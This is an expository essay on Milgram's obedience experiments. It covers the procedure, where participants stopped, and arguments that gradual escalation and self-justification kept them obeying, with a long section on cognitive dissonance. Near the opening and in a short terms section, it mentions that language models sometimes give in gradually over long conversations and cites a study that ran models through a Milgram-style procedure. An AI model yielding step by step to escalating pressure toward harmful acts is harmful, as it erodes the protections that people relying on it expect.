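# Gradual escalation and self-justification in Milgram-style obedience experiments

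## Milgram's shock series and what people did on it

Stanley Milgram, a psychologist at Yale University, ran a set of obedience experiments in 1961 and 1962 to find out how far ordinary people would go in hurting a stranger when someone in authority told them to. The experimenter told each participant to give another person electric shocks, starting at 15 volts and rising in 15-volt steps to 450. The shocks were fake, but the participants did not know it. In the best-known versions, about two thirds of the participants continued to 450 volts.

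Psychologists disagree about why people kept giving shocks. Milgram came to think that people under orders stop seeing themselves as responsible for what they do. Another explanation is that each shock is only slightly stronger than the one before, so refusing the next one seems to admit that the last was already wrong, and people may keep going to avoid that admission. This is a form of self-justification, which means changing one's beliefs or later behavior to make past actions seem right. Researchers now ask a related question about language models, which sometimes give in gradually over a long conversation. Judging the self-justification explanation requires knowing in some detail what happened in Milgram's laboratory, and in what order.

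### The procedure as the teacher met it

Each session involved three people. The real participant was always the *teacher*. One actor played the *learner*, who seemed to receive the shocks, and another played the *experimenter*, who gave the orders.

Milgram recruited his teachers through an advertisement in the New Haven Register in June 1961. According to *Knife Stick Word Arrow*, an article in the Yale student magazine The New Journal, the advertisement asked for five hundred men, offered four dollars for an hour, and invited barbers, clerks, factory workers and businessmen, among others. It presented the research as a study of memory and learning. Only 296 people answered, Milgram recalled in *Obedience to Authority* (1974), so he also wrote to several thousand residents listed in the telephone directory, and about 12 percent of them replied.

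Milgram's first published experiment, in *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (1963), had 40 teachers, all men between 20 and 50. Each received $4.50, and the experimenter told them the money was theirs for coming, whatever happened afterwards. A 31-year-old biology teacher with a stern manner and a grey technician's coat played the experimenter. Milgram had trained a mild 47-year-old accountant to play the learner.

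The experimenter told the two men that scientists knew very little about how punishment affects learning, and had them draw slips of paper to decide who would be the teacher and who the learner. Both slips said "Teacher". The teacher then watched the experimenter strap the learner into a chair in the next room and attach an electrode to his wrist, with paste to prevent blisters and burns. When the learner asked a scripted question, the experimenter replied that the shocks could be extremely painful but would cause no permanent tissue damage.

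Back in the main room, the teacher sat down at the shock generator and received a 45-volt shock to the wrist from the third switch. Gibson notes in *The Obedience Experiments* (2019) that this was the only real shock in the procedure. It helped convince the teacher that the machine worked and gave him a sense of the scale, since the last switch was labeled with ten times the voltage.

The lesson was a memory test. The teacher read out pairs of words, such as "blue box" and "wild duck", then gave the first word of each pair with four possible partners, such as sky, ink, box and lamp for "blue". The learner answered by pressing one of four buttons, which lit up a number on top of the generator. The learner followed a script with about three wrong answers to every right one. After a wrong answer, the teacher had to say that it was wrong, announce the voltage, press the switch and read out the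 correct answer. The teacher also had to move one switch higher for every error, a rule Milgram called the key command.

The panel had 30 switches in a row. Each group of four had a label, from Slight Shock to Danger: Severe Shock, and the last two switches were marked only XXX. Each switch was 15 volts higher than the one before, so the second shock was double the first, but the last was only a little over 3 percent stronger than the one before it. The whole panel was visible from the start, so the teacher could see where the rule would lead if the learner kept making mistakes.

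Each teacher also had a rehearsal, because Milgram had found in pretests that people needed practice with the routine. The teacher worked through ten words, and the learner got seven of them wrong, which took the teacher up to 105 volts. He then went back to 15 volts for the main run, with instructions to repeat the list until the learner knew every pair.

A teacher who hesitated or objected met with a *prod*, one of the experimenter's scripted replies. There were four, and the experimenter used them in a fixed order, moving to the next only when the last had failed:

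1. "Please continue", or "Please go on"
2. "The experiment requires that you continue"
3. "It is absolutely essential that you continue"
4. "You have no other choice, you must go on"

If the teacher still refused after the fourth prod, the session ended. If he gave way and balked again later, the experimenter started over from the first. The experimenter also had special replies to two objections. If a teacher worried about injury, the experimenter repeated that there was no permanent tissue damage, and if a teacher said that the learner wanted to stop, he answered that the lesson had to go on whether the learner liked it or not. He had no means of enforcing these instructions. Some of the men who quit hardly argued and just got up from the chair.

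### When the learner protests

In early pilot sessions the learner made no sound once the shocks began, and virtually every participant went to the end of the panel despite the voltages and warning labels. Milgram wanted to measure the different points at which people would break off, so he added protests from the learner to give them a reason to resist.

In the 1963 version, the learner made no sound during the first 19 shocks and kept answering questions. At 300 volts he pounded on the wall and stopped answering. Teachers usually then turned to the experimenter, who told them to wait five to ten seconds, count the missing answer as an error and give the next higher shock. The learner pounded again at 315 volts and was not heard from after that.

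In the later voice version, the teacher hears the learner through the wall much earlier. The learner grunts at 75 volts. At 150 volts he demands to be let out and refuses to go on, and he keeps repeating the demand after that. By 270 volts he is screaming, and after 330 he falls silent. The table sets both schedules beside the panel and shows where the men in the 1963 experiment stopped.

| Label | Volts | Learner in the 1963 version | Learner in the voice version | Last shock given, 1963 (number of men) |
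|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slight Shock | 15–60 | Silent | Silent | 0 |
| Moderate Shock | 75–120 | Silent | Grunts at 75, 90 and 105; shouts at 120 that the shocks are becoming painful | 0 |
| Strong Shock | 135–180 | Silent | Groans at 135; demands release at 150; cries at 180 that he cannot stand the pain | 0 |
| Very Strong Shock | 195–240 | Silent | Keeps demanding release | 0 |
| Intense Shock | 255–300 | Pounds on the wall at 300; answers cease | Agonized scream by 270; refuses at 300 to answer any more | 5 (all at 300) |
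| Extreme Intensity Shock | 315–360 | Pounds at 315, then silent | Violent scream at 315; silent after 330 | 8 (4 at 315, 2 at 330, 1 at 345, 1 at 360) |
| Danger: Severe Shock | 375–420 | Silent | Silent | 1 (at 375) |
| XXX | 435–450 | Silent | Silent | 26 (at 450, the end) |

The learner's shouting made little difference to how many teachers finished. In the voice version, 25 of 40 reached 450 volts, compared with 26 of 40 in the version with the pounding. In a later version, the learner mentioned a heart complaint before the first shock and again in his protests, and Gibson lists 26 of 40 for that one too.

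### Where the forty men stopped

Milgram described the experiment to fourteen Yale psychology students and asked them to predict how a hundred Americans would behave in it. Their guesses for the share who would reach 450 volts ranged from 0 to 3 percent. In the experiment, 26 of the 40 men, or 65 percent, gave every shock on the panel. The other 14 stopped between 300 volts, the twentieth switch, and 375 volts.

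Nine of the 14 men who refused to continue gave their last shock at 300 or 315 volts, the two points at which the learner pounded on the wall. In this report, a *breakpoint* is a change in the situation marked enough to give a person a reason to stop now, when he did not stop before, and the first pounding looks like one. Two of the men who quit gave the knocking as their reason, and one of them added that he would hurt the learner's heart. The labels seem to have mattered much less, since no teacher refused as they went from Slight to Moderate to Strong and on to Intense Shock.

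Fourteen men are not many to build on, though, and several things change at the 300-volt switch at once. The learner protests for the first time, his answers stop, and the experimenter tells the teacher to treat silence as a mistake. Any of these could have moved the men who left. It is also easy to make too much of the bunching, because 35 of the 40 heard the first pounding and still pressed the next switch. (Psychologists have since calculated refusal rates level by level from stopping points like these.)

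### Tension, and whether the teachers believed it

Most of the men who went on were visibly agitated. "Subjects sweat, tremble, stutter and groan; but they obey," Milgram wrote in a letter that August, quoted in The New Journal. He also recorded men biting their lips and digging their fingernails into their flesh. Fourteen of the 40 had fits of nervous laughter. In three the laughter turned into uncontrollable seizures, and Milgram had to halt the session for one of them, a 46-year-old encyclopedia salesman. An observer watched a confident businessman become a stuttering wreck within twenty minutes. The man muttered that they should stop, but he obeyed to the end.

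Some teachers stayed composed throughout. But when Milgram asked participants afterwards how tense they had felt at the worst moment, the obedient ones reported slightly more tension than those who had defied him. Although he admitted that such ratings are rough, they make it hard to argue that the people who finished were the ones who did not mind. An explanation of obedience has to cover people who went on while plainly wishing to stop.

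Milgram reported that, with few exceptions, the men believed the situation was real. When asked how painful the last few shocks had been for the learner, they gave an average rating of 13.42 on a scale that ended at 14. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, reports on a more recent study in which Hollander and Turowetz listened to recordings of 91 interviews from the end of the sessions, 46 of them with obedient teachers. Most participants doubted that anyone had come to serious harm. Both findings can be true, because a shock can be very painful without causing injury, as the experimenter had told the teachers. A teacher who believed him faced a milder choice than the label "Danger: Severe Shock" suggests.

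The tapes also show that teachers often departed from the prescribed procedure. Petrova (2026), in *Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram's obedience experiments*, describes an analysis by David Kaposi and David Sumeghy of 136 sessions from four conditions close to the standard one. They checked every shock against the steps the teacher was supposed to follow, from reading the question to giving the correct answer. No fully obedient teacher followed every step throughout, though none ever failed to give the shock. On average, these teachers broke the rules in 48.4 percent of their shock sequences, compared with 30.6 percent for teachers who later quit, counting only the period when the quitters were still complying. The most common violation was reading the next question aloud over the learner's screams, when he could hardly have heard it. The recordings cannot establish whether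 teachers broke the rules because of stress, forgetfulness or a way of coping, but they do show that teachers kept giving stronger shocks after the lesson meant to justify them had largely broken down.

### One order for everyone

Milgram had thought about the steps beforehand. For *Looking back*, Russell (2010) went through Milgram's papers at Yale and found designs for the shock machine with 9 switches, then 10, then 12 and finally 30. In a January 1961 research proposal, Milgram wondered whether to tell people at the outset the worst he might ask of them, or whether compliance is "best extracted piecemeal". Russell infers from the growing number of switches that Milgram favoured the piecemeal approach. *Milgram's personal archive reveals how he created the 'strongest obedience situation'* (Jarrett, 2010) reports that over the same period Milgram replaced the label LETHAL at the end of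 the panel with the vaguer XXX.

Milgram never tested how much the gradual series contributed to obedience, though he raised the question himself. A teacher who pressed the 300-volt switch in the 1963 experiment had already pressed 19 others, or 26 counting the rehearsal. Measuring the effect of those earlier shocks would require a second group of teachers whom the experimenter told to give 300 volts straight away, or a panel with a few large steps instead of thirty small ones. Without such a comparison, the 65 percent figure fits equally well with the idea that the gradual series produced most of the obedience and the idea that the same men would have given a strong shock at once if a scientist had asked for it.

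*Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) lists 23 of Milgram's other conditions, with 780 participants in all, and he did not set out to vary the size of the step in any of them. Instead, he moved the learner nearer, sent the experimenter out of the room, added rebellious fellow teachers and rented a shabby office in another town. He came closest to varying it in a condition where teachers chose the shock level themselves. One of the 40 teachers used 450 volts, and 95 percent stayed below 150 throughout. So a finely graded panel does not by itself lead people to give stronger and stronger shocks. But this condition removed both the order to go higher and the fixed sequence of increases, so its results cannot separate their effects.

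In 1963 Milgram listed thirteen features of the experiment that might account for the obedience or for the strain it caused, including Yale's reputation and the teacher's promise to help. He did not list the small size of the steps. By 1974 his theory could accommodate the graded series as one of several "binding factors" that keep a person in the situation, and in 1981 the psychologist Steven Gilbert published an argument centred on it.

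### Terms for language models

*Assessing Social Alignment* (2024) put several language models through a version of Milgram's procedure and recorded how far each of them went. A language model is a program that continues the text it receives. Each message in a conversation with one is a *turn*. Anthropic trains its Claude models on alternating user and assistant turns, and the model writes the assistant's turns. Before it answers, the model reads the *conversation history*, which is all the earlier messages, including its own replies. Anthropic's interface for developers doesn't store this history by default, so developers send all of it with every request. A *refusal* is a reply in which the model declines to do what the user asks. OpenAI (2025) wants its models to follow instructions from users and developers except in certain categories, where they must either refuse or keep the answer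 within safe limits.

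## The argument that small steps trap people

Milgram devoted a single paragraph to this argument in the theoretical part of *Obedience to Authority*, where he asked what a teacher would have to go through to stop. He listed the sequence of shocks first among the *binding factors* that keep a teacher from quitting, ahead of the teacher's obligations to the experimenter and his anxiety about defying him. A shorter list in the book's opening chapter leaves out the sequence and names politeness, the promise to help and the awkwardness of withdrawing.

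Milgram argued that after the opening instructions, the experimenter never asks for anything new and only tells the teacher to continue. As the shocks become more painful, the teacher has to justify to himself what he has already done, and "one form of justification is to go to the end". Stopping would mean admitting that everything up to then was bad, while pressing the next switch lets him keep believing that it was acceptable. In Milgram's account, each shock causes discomfort that the next one relieves.

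This version does not depend on the steps being small. A teacher who had given 100 volts and was then told to give 300 would also have earlier shocks to justify. Milgram wrote that the teacher becomes involved piecemeal, but he did not say how large the pieces had to be.

Gilbert's argument in *Another Look at the Milgram Obedience Studies* (1981) depends on how the shocks progress. One of his claims is that the harmless start gets people to cooperate before they understand what they are cooperating with. Grzyb and Dolinski (2025), in *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, describe the first switch as little more than a way to let the learner feel that he has made a mistake. People have little reason to refuse to press it, and according to Milgram nobody ever did. By the time the learner wants to get out, the teacher has been shocking him for a while.

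Gilbert also argues that people need a breakpoint to change course, and that a series rising by equal steps never gives them one. The equal steps are a separate feature from the harmless start, since a series could start at 15 volts and then jump to 300, or start at 300 and rise in small, equal steps.

### Later versions

In a 1980 essay on the Holocaust, John Sabini and Maury Silver argued that a teacher who decides the next shock is improper undercuts his justification for giving the last one, since the two shocks are almost the same.

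The social psychologist Lee Ross was more interested in how people fail to stop. In *The Person and the Situation* (1991), he and Richard Nisbett wrote that the teacher needed a rationale for his decision "to desist now when he hadn't desisted earlier". The passage, quoted in Zeller's *Virtue, Virtue Skepticism, and the Milgram Studies* (2007), adds that the rationale had to satisfy the teacher himself, the experimenter and perhaps even the learner. The problem is therefore partly social, because a teacher might admit to himself that he should have stopped earlier and still not know what to say to the experimenter.

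In 1988 Ross described the experiments as showing "ineffective and indecisive disobedience", a phrase quoted in a W. W. Norton psychology textbook. According to the textbook, nearly all the teachers tried to get out of the experiment somehow, and some stood up in defiance and then sat down again. Without a breakpoint, people like these, who already want to stop, lack an excuse to do so.

The psychologist Jerry Burger treats the small steps as one of several influences. *Situational Features in Milgram's Experiment That Kept His Participants Shocking* (Burger, 2014) lists them beside the novelty of the situation, the chance to deny responsibility and the lack of time to think. In *Alive and well after all these years*, Burger (2011) suggested that the steps may work because people need to be consistent, and because they may come to see themselves as the kind of person who gives shocks in this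 setting. The need for consistency is close to what Milgram had in mind, and psychologists usually explain it by *cognitive dissonance*, the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs. The change in how people see themselves does not require any discomfort or anything to justify.

Burger also compared the procedure to the *foot-in-the-door effect*, in which people who agree to a small request become more likely to agree to a large one. In *Perpetrator as a Potential Victim*, Grzyb and Dolinski (2017) called the shock series a "multiple foot-in-the-door" and added that nobody had yet demonstrated this in a Milgram-style experiment. They later reported two studies of their own in *Multiple Feet-in-the-Door and Obedience* (2020).

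These writers agree that the gradual series matters but give different reasons. Self-justification is the most specific reason and the easiest to analyze.

### The argument laid out

Suppose the teacher has just given shock number *n*. The self-justification argument then runs:

1. The teacher gave shock *n* willingly.
2. Shock *n* + 1 is barely different from shock *n*.
3. So if it is wrong to give shock *n* + 1, it was wrong to give shock *n*.
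4. The teacher avoids concluding that he has done wrong.
5. So he gives shock *n* + 1.

After the participant gives the shock, he goes through the same sequence again, having now given a slightly stronger one. Twenty-nine rounds take him from 15 volts to 450.

The small-steps argument describes how people behave, so the reasoning it attributes to them can be bad as long as they find it persuasive. Finding the flaws in that reasoning is still useful, because each one is a reason a teacher could have used to stop, and the argument then has to account for why so few did.

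The word "willingly" fits the opening shocks well enough, but it fits the later ones less well. By 300 volts many teachers had argued, trembled and heard the experimenter's prods. A teacher who gives a shock under protest has less to justify afterwards, because he can tell himself that he never wanted to do it. Milgram noticed that some teachers took comfort in feeling that inwardly, at least, they had been on the right side. The pressure that kept people giving shocks may therefore have weakened their need to justify themselves.

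### How different the next shock is

Shock number *n* is 15*n* volts, so the proportional increase to the next shock is 1/*n*. This increase is 100 percent from the first shock to the second and shrinks with each later step. The learner's responses in the voice version do not follow this pattern.

| From | To | Increase | What the learner does after the stronger shock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 volts | 30 volts | 100% | Nothing |
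| 60 volts | 75 volts | 25% | Grunts for the first time |
| 105 volts | 120 volts | 14.3% | Shouts that the shocks are becoming painful |
| 135 volts | 150 volts | 11.1% | Demands to be let out |
| 285 volts | 300 volts | 5.3% | Refuses to answer any more |
| 330 volts | 345 volts | 4.5% | Makes no sound |
| 435 volts | 450 volts | 3.4% | Makes no sound |

The size of the step cannot by itself explain where people stop. The largest proportional increases come at the start, so if large increases made people stop, they would stop at 30 volts. In the 1963 experiment nobody stopped before 300 volts, and by then each new shock was only about 5 percent stronger than the last. But because the proportional increase shrinks as the voltage rises, comparing each shock with the previous one becomes more reassuring as the shocks become more dangerous.

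Volts are also a poor measure of harm. Through a fixed resistance, electrical power rises with the square of the voltage, so a 450-volt shock delivers 900 times the power of a 15-volt one. On the panel's evenly spaced switches, the step from 435 to 450 volts looks the same as the step from 15 to 30, but it adds 59 times the power of the first shock. Teachers had no reason to work this out.

A more serious problem is that the shocks differ in more than voltage. Until the teacher presses the 150-volt switch, he is punishing a man who has complained but is still taking part, and after that the man has demanded to leave. According to Burger, Gilbert himself saw this as a change in the kind of request, not only in its degree, and thought it allowed some teachers to stop because the next shock no longer seemed like the same act.

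The points at which people stopped fit that reading. Packer (2008), in *Identifying Systematic Disobedience in Milgram's Obedience Experiments*, combined data from eight of the experiments and found that people were most likely to disobey at 150 volts in every one. This is when the learner first asks to be released. Experiments with less obedience overall had more disobedience at 150 volts, and no other voltage showed this relationship. The learner's increasingly intense expressions of pain were not associated with disobedience. Pain and voltage can increase gradually, but the first request to leave is a distinct change.

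This is good evidence for Gilbert's claim that people leave at breakpoints. It also makes the claim less useful for explaining obedience in the voice version, because the series there had a conspicuous breakpoint a third of the way up. In the version that Burger treats as the basic one, about four in five teachers went past it. They had a new reason to stop but continued anyway, so something other than the lack of a reason must have kept them going.

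Burger reports that teachers who continued after 150 volts had a 79 percent chance of going on to the end. According to his summary, Packer thinks that at 150 volts the teacher has to decide whether the learner's right to leave outweighs the experimenter's wish to continue, and that every later shock reinforces the decision. If that is right, people become trapped at 150 volts rather than at the first shock of 15. But the same figure would result if the people readiest to disobey left at 150 volts and those who remained had been more obedient all along. The 1963 results are ambiguous in the same way, because all 26 men who gave the 390-volt shock also gave the remaining four.

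### Whether condemning one shock condemns the one before

Two shocks of almost equal strength may not be equally wrong, because the teacher may have learned something in between. One of Milgram's teachers, a professor of Old Testament, refused to go on after 150 volts in the version where the learner sat in the same room. *The Obedience Experiments* reproduces his argument with the experimenter, in which he said of the learner, "If he doesn't want to continue, I'm taking orders from him." This reason for stopping did not imply that his earlier shocks were wrong, because as far as he knew, the learner had been willing until then.

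Other teachers objected in ways that implied they had been wrong to give the earlier shocks. An electrical engineer whom Milgram called Jan Rensaleer objected that he knew from his work what shocks do to people. He had known this when he sat down, so his reason counted against the earlier shocks as much as the next one. He gave it anyway and apologized. At least some people, then, can accept the implication that they should have stopped sooner.

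Harm can also add up. By the time the teacher reaches the twentieth switch, the learner has received 19 shocks, and a person may be able to stand ten shocks but not twenty. A teacher could consistently believe that each earlier shock was tolerable when he gave it and that one more would be too many.

Zeller makes a simpler objection. She asks why the teacher could not cite the progression itself as his reason, and say that the learner was screaming more now and he wanted to quit. Some teachers did more or less that. She suggests that most found it difficult because they wanted to seem rational and cooperative, and did not want to make much of changes that the experimenter treated as unimportant. Her larger aim is to show that the experiments reveal stable character traits such as cooperativeness, which some philosophers think the results disprove. One can accept her point about the steps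 without settling that dispute. A graded series makes the available reasons for stopping sound weak, to a degree that depends on who is listening, but it does not strictly prevent anyone from giving one.

The argument resembles the ancient puzzle of the heap. One grain of sand is not a heap, and adding a single grain never seems to turn a non-heap into a heap, so it appears that no amount of sand can be a heap. Similarly, one 15-volt shock is acceptable, and 15 more volts never seem to make an acceptable shock unacceptable, so 450 volts must be acceptable too. The teacher in the self-justification argument reasons in the other direction, from the wrongness of the next shock to the wrongness of the one just given, but also assumes that neighboring shocks are either both acceptable or both wrong. If this were true of every pair on the panel, anyone who thought the 450-volt shock was wrong would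 have to think the 15-volt shock was wrong too. Hardly anyone thinks so, and the assumption must therefore be false for at least one pair.

Sabini and Silver pointed out how hard it is to say where the teacher's action becomes wrong. It changes gradually from blameless to unconscionable, and although there must be a line between the two, nothing on the shock panel marks it.

One answer is that wrongness comes in degrees as well. If it rose evenly from nothing at 15 volts to its full amount at 450, each step would add one twenty-ninth of it. A teacher who refused to give 165 volts would then be admitting that 150 had been nearly as bad, but neither would be very bad. A teacher who refused at 450 would be admitting that he had just done something close to the worst act on the panel. The longer he put off stopping, the more it would hurt his opinion of himself. This claim is more modest and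 more plausible than the claim that any refusal condemns everything he has done.

A person can also know that he has crossed a line without knowing where it was. The teacher at 330 volts can see that this shock is wrong without identifying the first wrong one. Instead of comparing it with the previous shock, he could compare it with the first and see that the voltage is now 22 times as high. The gradual series keeps his attention on the previous shock, though the whole panel is visible throughout.

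### The wish to have done no wrong

The argument also requires that teachers gave each shock to feel better about the last, and Milgram's own observations offer mixed support for this motive. Many teachers became harsh about the learner after shocking him. According to Milgram, "He was so stupid and stubborn he deserved to get shocked" was a common type of remark, and he thought these people needed to see their victim as unworthy once they had acted against him. This looks like self-justification, but a teacher who has persuaded himself that the learner deserved the shocks no longer needs to give another to feel better about the last.

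Milgram described teachers who were totally convinced that what they were doing was wrong but still could not break with the experimenter. This counts against the idea that people keep pressing switches to avoid concluding that they have done wrong. These teachers had already reached that conclusion, so a belief in their own innocence was not what kept them there.

Milgram's theory also contains a tension between self-justification and what he called the *agentic state*, the loss of responsibility in people under orders. He wrote that in this state a person's actions no longer affect his view of himself, which would leave him with nothing to justify. Milgram could reply that the state was only partial in his laboratory, and he did take the teachers' visible strain as a sign of that. Both ideas could then apply, but the tension would remain, since a teacher needs to justify himself only to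 the extent that he still feels responsible.

Burger's shortened replication, which ended just after the 150-volt shock, offers some evidence on whether self-justification keeps people obeying. He and his colleagues later searched the transcripts for remarks suggesting that participants felt personally responsible for the learner. Among people who quit early, 66.7 percent made at least one such remark, compared with 12.2 percent of those who obeyed to the end. If obedient people were driven by the need to defend their own actions, one might expect more of them to talk about responsibility. They may have already justified themselves by handing responsibility to the experimenter, but this way of protecting their self-image would have worked equally well at 15 volts or at 450, so the small steps would have had little to do with it.

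Stopping may protect a person's self-image as well as continuing does. Someone who stops can say he did so as soon as he realized how bad things were, while someone who continues has another, stronger shock to justify. The argument that small steps trap people works best if the person is thinking only about the next few seconds, when pressing the switch postpones an unpleasant thought and refusing brings it on at once. Milgram's teachers may well have been thinking this way, since they were busy reading out word pairs and had been told to keep up the pace.

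### Predictions that could fail

If small steps trap people, changes to the procedure should have effects that an experimenter can measure:

- When the series starts high, for example at 300 volts, fewer teachers should give that shock than when they reach it from 15.
- When something marked interrupts the series, more teachers should stop there than at the switches on either side.
- When teachers have given more shocks without any protest from the learner, fewer of them should stop at the first protest.

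Burger guesses that few people, if any, would press the 450-volt switch if the experimenter told them to start with it. Zeller draws a similar prediction from Ross and Nisbett's account, but she would explain the result differently. She argues that most people have at least enough compassion to recoil from sudden, severe harm, and enough sense of justice to object to a terrible punishment for one wrong answer. A high rate of refusal would therefore fit the self-justification argument but wouldn't favor it over other explanations. If most people obeyed, the result would be more informative, because it would count against any explanation that relies on the earlier shocks.

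Milgram came close to testing a clear break between one shock and the next in a condition where the learner agreed to take part only if he could leave when he said so. Once he demanded to leave, the next shock would violate that agreement, which the earlier ones had not. In that condition, 16 of 40 teachers still went to the end, compared with 26 of 40 in the version with the heart complaint but no such agreement. The drop fits the argument that small steps trap people, but the agreement also gave the learner a stronger claim to be released, which might have moved teachers who never thought about their earlier shocks.

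The two best-known versions of the experiment allow a rough test of whether longer compliance makes refusal less likely. In the 1963 experiment, teachers had given 20 shocks when the learner first pounded on the wall, and 5 of the 40 stopped there. In the version that Burger uses for comparison, teachers had given 10 shocks when the learner first demanded to be let out, and about 18 percent, or 7 of 40, stopped. Fewer teachers stopped after the longer run of shocks, which fits the argument. But the difference is only two men, and pounding on a wall is a vaguer message than asking to leave.

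Even a clear success on all three counts would leave open whether people were protecting their opinion of themselves or just lacked a good enough reason to give the experimenter. Ross and Nisbett thought that virtually nobody would have obeyed to the end if the teacher had had a panic button that released him from the experiment at once. Pressing it would still imply that the earlier shocks had been wrong, so a person trapped by self-justification should find it almost as hard as refusing aloud, while a person who could not face arguing with the experimenter should find it easy. But the button would also show teachers that stopping was allowed, which might be enough to make some of them stop.

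## Justifying what one has already done

Milgram's idea that teachers go on to defend the shocks they have already given rests on a broader claim that people adjust their beliefs to fit their actions. Leon Festinger, a social psychologist at Stanford, made that claim in his 1957 theory of cognitive dissonance. He called two beliefs dissonant if one implies the opposite of the other, and argued that people look for ways to end the discomfort of holding both. A smoker who knows that smoking is bad for him can quit, but he can also doubt the evidence or decide that the pleasure is worth the risk.

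The theory makes a specific prediction about people who act against their own opinions under pressure. Festinger and Carlsmith (1959), in *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance*, expressed it as a fraction. Call *D* the combined weight of everything a person knows that conflicts with what he did, and *C* the combined weight of everything that supports it, such as a reward, a threat or a good cause. The amount of dissonance then depends on

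*D* / (*D* + *C*)

Pressure adds to *C*, so more pressure means less dissonance. Someone who lies for a large bribe knows why he did it, but someone who tells the same lie for a trivial sum has no such explanation. Since he has already told the lie, the easiest way to reduce the dissonance may be to decide that it was more or less true. Dissonance should be greatest when the pressure was just enough to make the person act.

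### The one-dollar experiment

Festinger and Carlsmith tested this on 71 male students. Each spent half an hour putting spools on a tray and taking them off again, then another half hour turning 48 square pegs a quarter turn at a time. The researcher then pretended the experiment was over and explained that it was about expectations, and that an assistant told some students beforehand that the tasks were fun. The control group went on to an interview. With everyone else, the researcher acted embarrassed, said the assistant couldn't come that day, and offered the student either one dollar or twenty to stand in for him and be on call in future.

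The next participant was a young woman who secretly worked for the researchers. When she said that a friend had found the experiment boring, most of the students assured her that it was very interesting. Afterwards an interviewer, supposedly working on a separate survey for the psychology department, asked each student to rate the tasks. The interviewer didn't know which group the student was in.

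| Average rating, from −5 to +5 | Control group, no lie | Lied for $1 | Lied for $20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How enjoyable the tasks were | −0.45 | +1.35 | −0.05 |
| Wish to take part in a similar experiment | −0.62 | +1.20 | −0.25 |

The students who had lied for a dollar reported enjoying the tasks most. With 20 students in each group, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between the two paid groups about three times in a hundred. Two raters scored recordings of the conversations and found the twenty-dollar students slightly more persuasive, if anything, so the one-dollar students had not convinced themselves by trying harder to persuade.

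The second row of the table is more relevant to obedience because it concerns what a person is willing to do next. The differences there are about as large but statistically weaker. A similar experiment would also have meant more work with pegs, and nobody asked the students to lie again. The experiment is evidence that an act can change an opinion, but it does not show whether the changed opinion makes a further act more likely.

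Festinger and Carlsmith discarded the results of 11 students, 7 of them from the one-dollar group. Most had been suspicious or had refused the money, but two had told the woman the truth, and another had demanded her phone number so that he could explain things later. These three had all received one dollar, and they dealt with the lie by undoing it. Leaving them out is reasonable in a study of how people live with a lie they have stuck to, but it also removes people who were unlikely to have changed their minds. Their counterparts in Milgram's laboratory were the participants who quit, and a theory of obedience has to explain why so few did.

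### Choice, harm and self-respect

According to *Cognitive Dissonance*, by Buttlar, Solovjeva and colleagues, psychologists later decided that acting against one's beliefs produces dissonance only if the person feels that he had a choice, believes that his action does harm, and feels responsible for it. Joel Cooper and Russell Fazio combined these conditions in 1984, counting harm only if the person could have foreseen it. Elliot Aronson, a former student of Festinger's, argued that dissonance is strongest when an action threatens a person's view of himself as decent and competent.

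Researchers in the 1960s developed the *induced-compliance* experiment to study choice. Students typically write an essay against their own opinion. The researcher reminds some of them that they are free to refuse and tells the others to begin. Researchers usually found that the students who felt free moved further toward the opinion in the essay.

Milgram's teacher is hard to place on this scale. He had volunteered and was free to leave, and his payment couldn't justify the shocks because it didn't depend on giving them. These conditions should strengthen dissonance. But a scientist was telling him to go on, and that outside justification should weaken it. In the last prod, the scientist told him that he had no other choice, and a teacher who believed this would have had little need to justify his actions to himself.

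The experimenter gave the prods in a fixed order, using the next only if the last one failed, so a reluctant teacher received roughly the least pressure that would keep him going. By Festinger and Carlsmith's reasoning, these teachers should have felt the most dissonance. Teachers who needed no prods were under more pressure than it took to move them, so they should have had less to justify.

If dissonance requires harm, the teacher in the 1963 version had fairly little to defend when the learner first pounded on the wall, because he had seen no earlier sign that the learner was in trouble. Yet most of the men gave the next shock. In the voice version, the teacher had heard five shocks hurt the learner before the learner demanded to leave. The need for justification should therefore have been stronger, but slightly more teachers stopped. Because the two protests were so different, this is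 only weak evidence against the theory. It is also doubtful that dissonance requires harm, since Eddie Harmon-Jones and colleagues reported in 1996 that people can change their attitudes without seeing any bad consequences.

Aronson's version fits the term "self-justification" best, but some critics thought it had moved far from Festinger's. Greenwald and Ronis (1978), in *Twenty Years of Cognitive Dissonance*, observed that the theory had come to be about protecting self-esteem instead of keeping one's beliefs consistent, and suggested that it might now be a different, older theory. Aronson's version implies that a teacher who thinks of himself as kind has more to defend after hurting someone, but also more reason to stop.

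### Why the theory doesn't predict obedience

Milgram did not measure how much the reasons for and against each shock weighed with a teacher, so one can't use Festinger and Carlsmith's fraction to say whether the teacher's dissonance grew or shrank as he moved along the panel. If, to use invented numbers, the reasons against a shock weigh 6 and the reasons for it weigh 2, the fraction is 6/(6 + 2), or 0.75. If a prod adds 4 to the reasons for, the fraction drops to 0.5. If the learner then screams and the reasons against rise to 10, it goes back up to about 0.63.

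If each shock adds 1 to *D* while *C* stays at 10, the fraction also grows by less with each shock, which fits the small-steps argument. It rises from 0.09 to 0.17 between the first shock and the second, but only from 0.744 to 0.750 between the last two. A teacher near the end of the panel would have a great deal to justify, and one more shock would hardly add to it. This assumes that all the shocks were equally bad, which they weren't, but it offers a reason other than relief why late shocks might be easy to give.

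Even if a teacher's dissonance was high, he had several ways to reduce it.

| What the teacher does | What happens to the next shock |
|---|---|
| Stops, and perhaps goes to check on the learner | He doesn't give it |
| Decides that the shocks do little harm | Easier to give, until the learner's cries make this hard to believe |
| Decides that the learner deserves them | Easier to give |
| Decides that the research is worth it | Easier to give |
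| Decides that the experimenter is responsible | Easier to give |
| Blames his unease on something else, such as the noise | No easier, but he has less need to change his mind |

The experimenter's scripted replies supplied some of these beliefs. A 1959 experiment gave slight evidence that people use the importance of science to justify what they have done. Students paid one dollar rated the scientific value of the peg-turning study higher than students paid twenty dollars did, but the difference was only suggestive, and the one-dollar group's ratings were not clearly higher than the control group's.

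Four of the six options make the next shock easier, but none of them requires it. Milgram made the stronger claim that continuing was itself a form of justification. This is odd in Festinger's terms, because another shock is one more act that conflicts with the teacher's values. It can help justify the earlier shocks only if the teacher has already partly persuaded himself that they are acceptable. Continuing would then support that belief, and stopping would contradict it. This may well describe some people, but only a fairly narrow group who have accepted the excuse and are still unsure enough to need to act on it.

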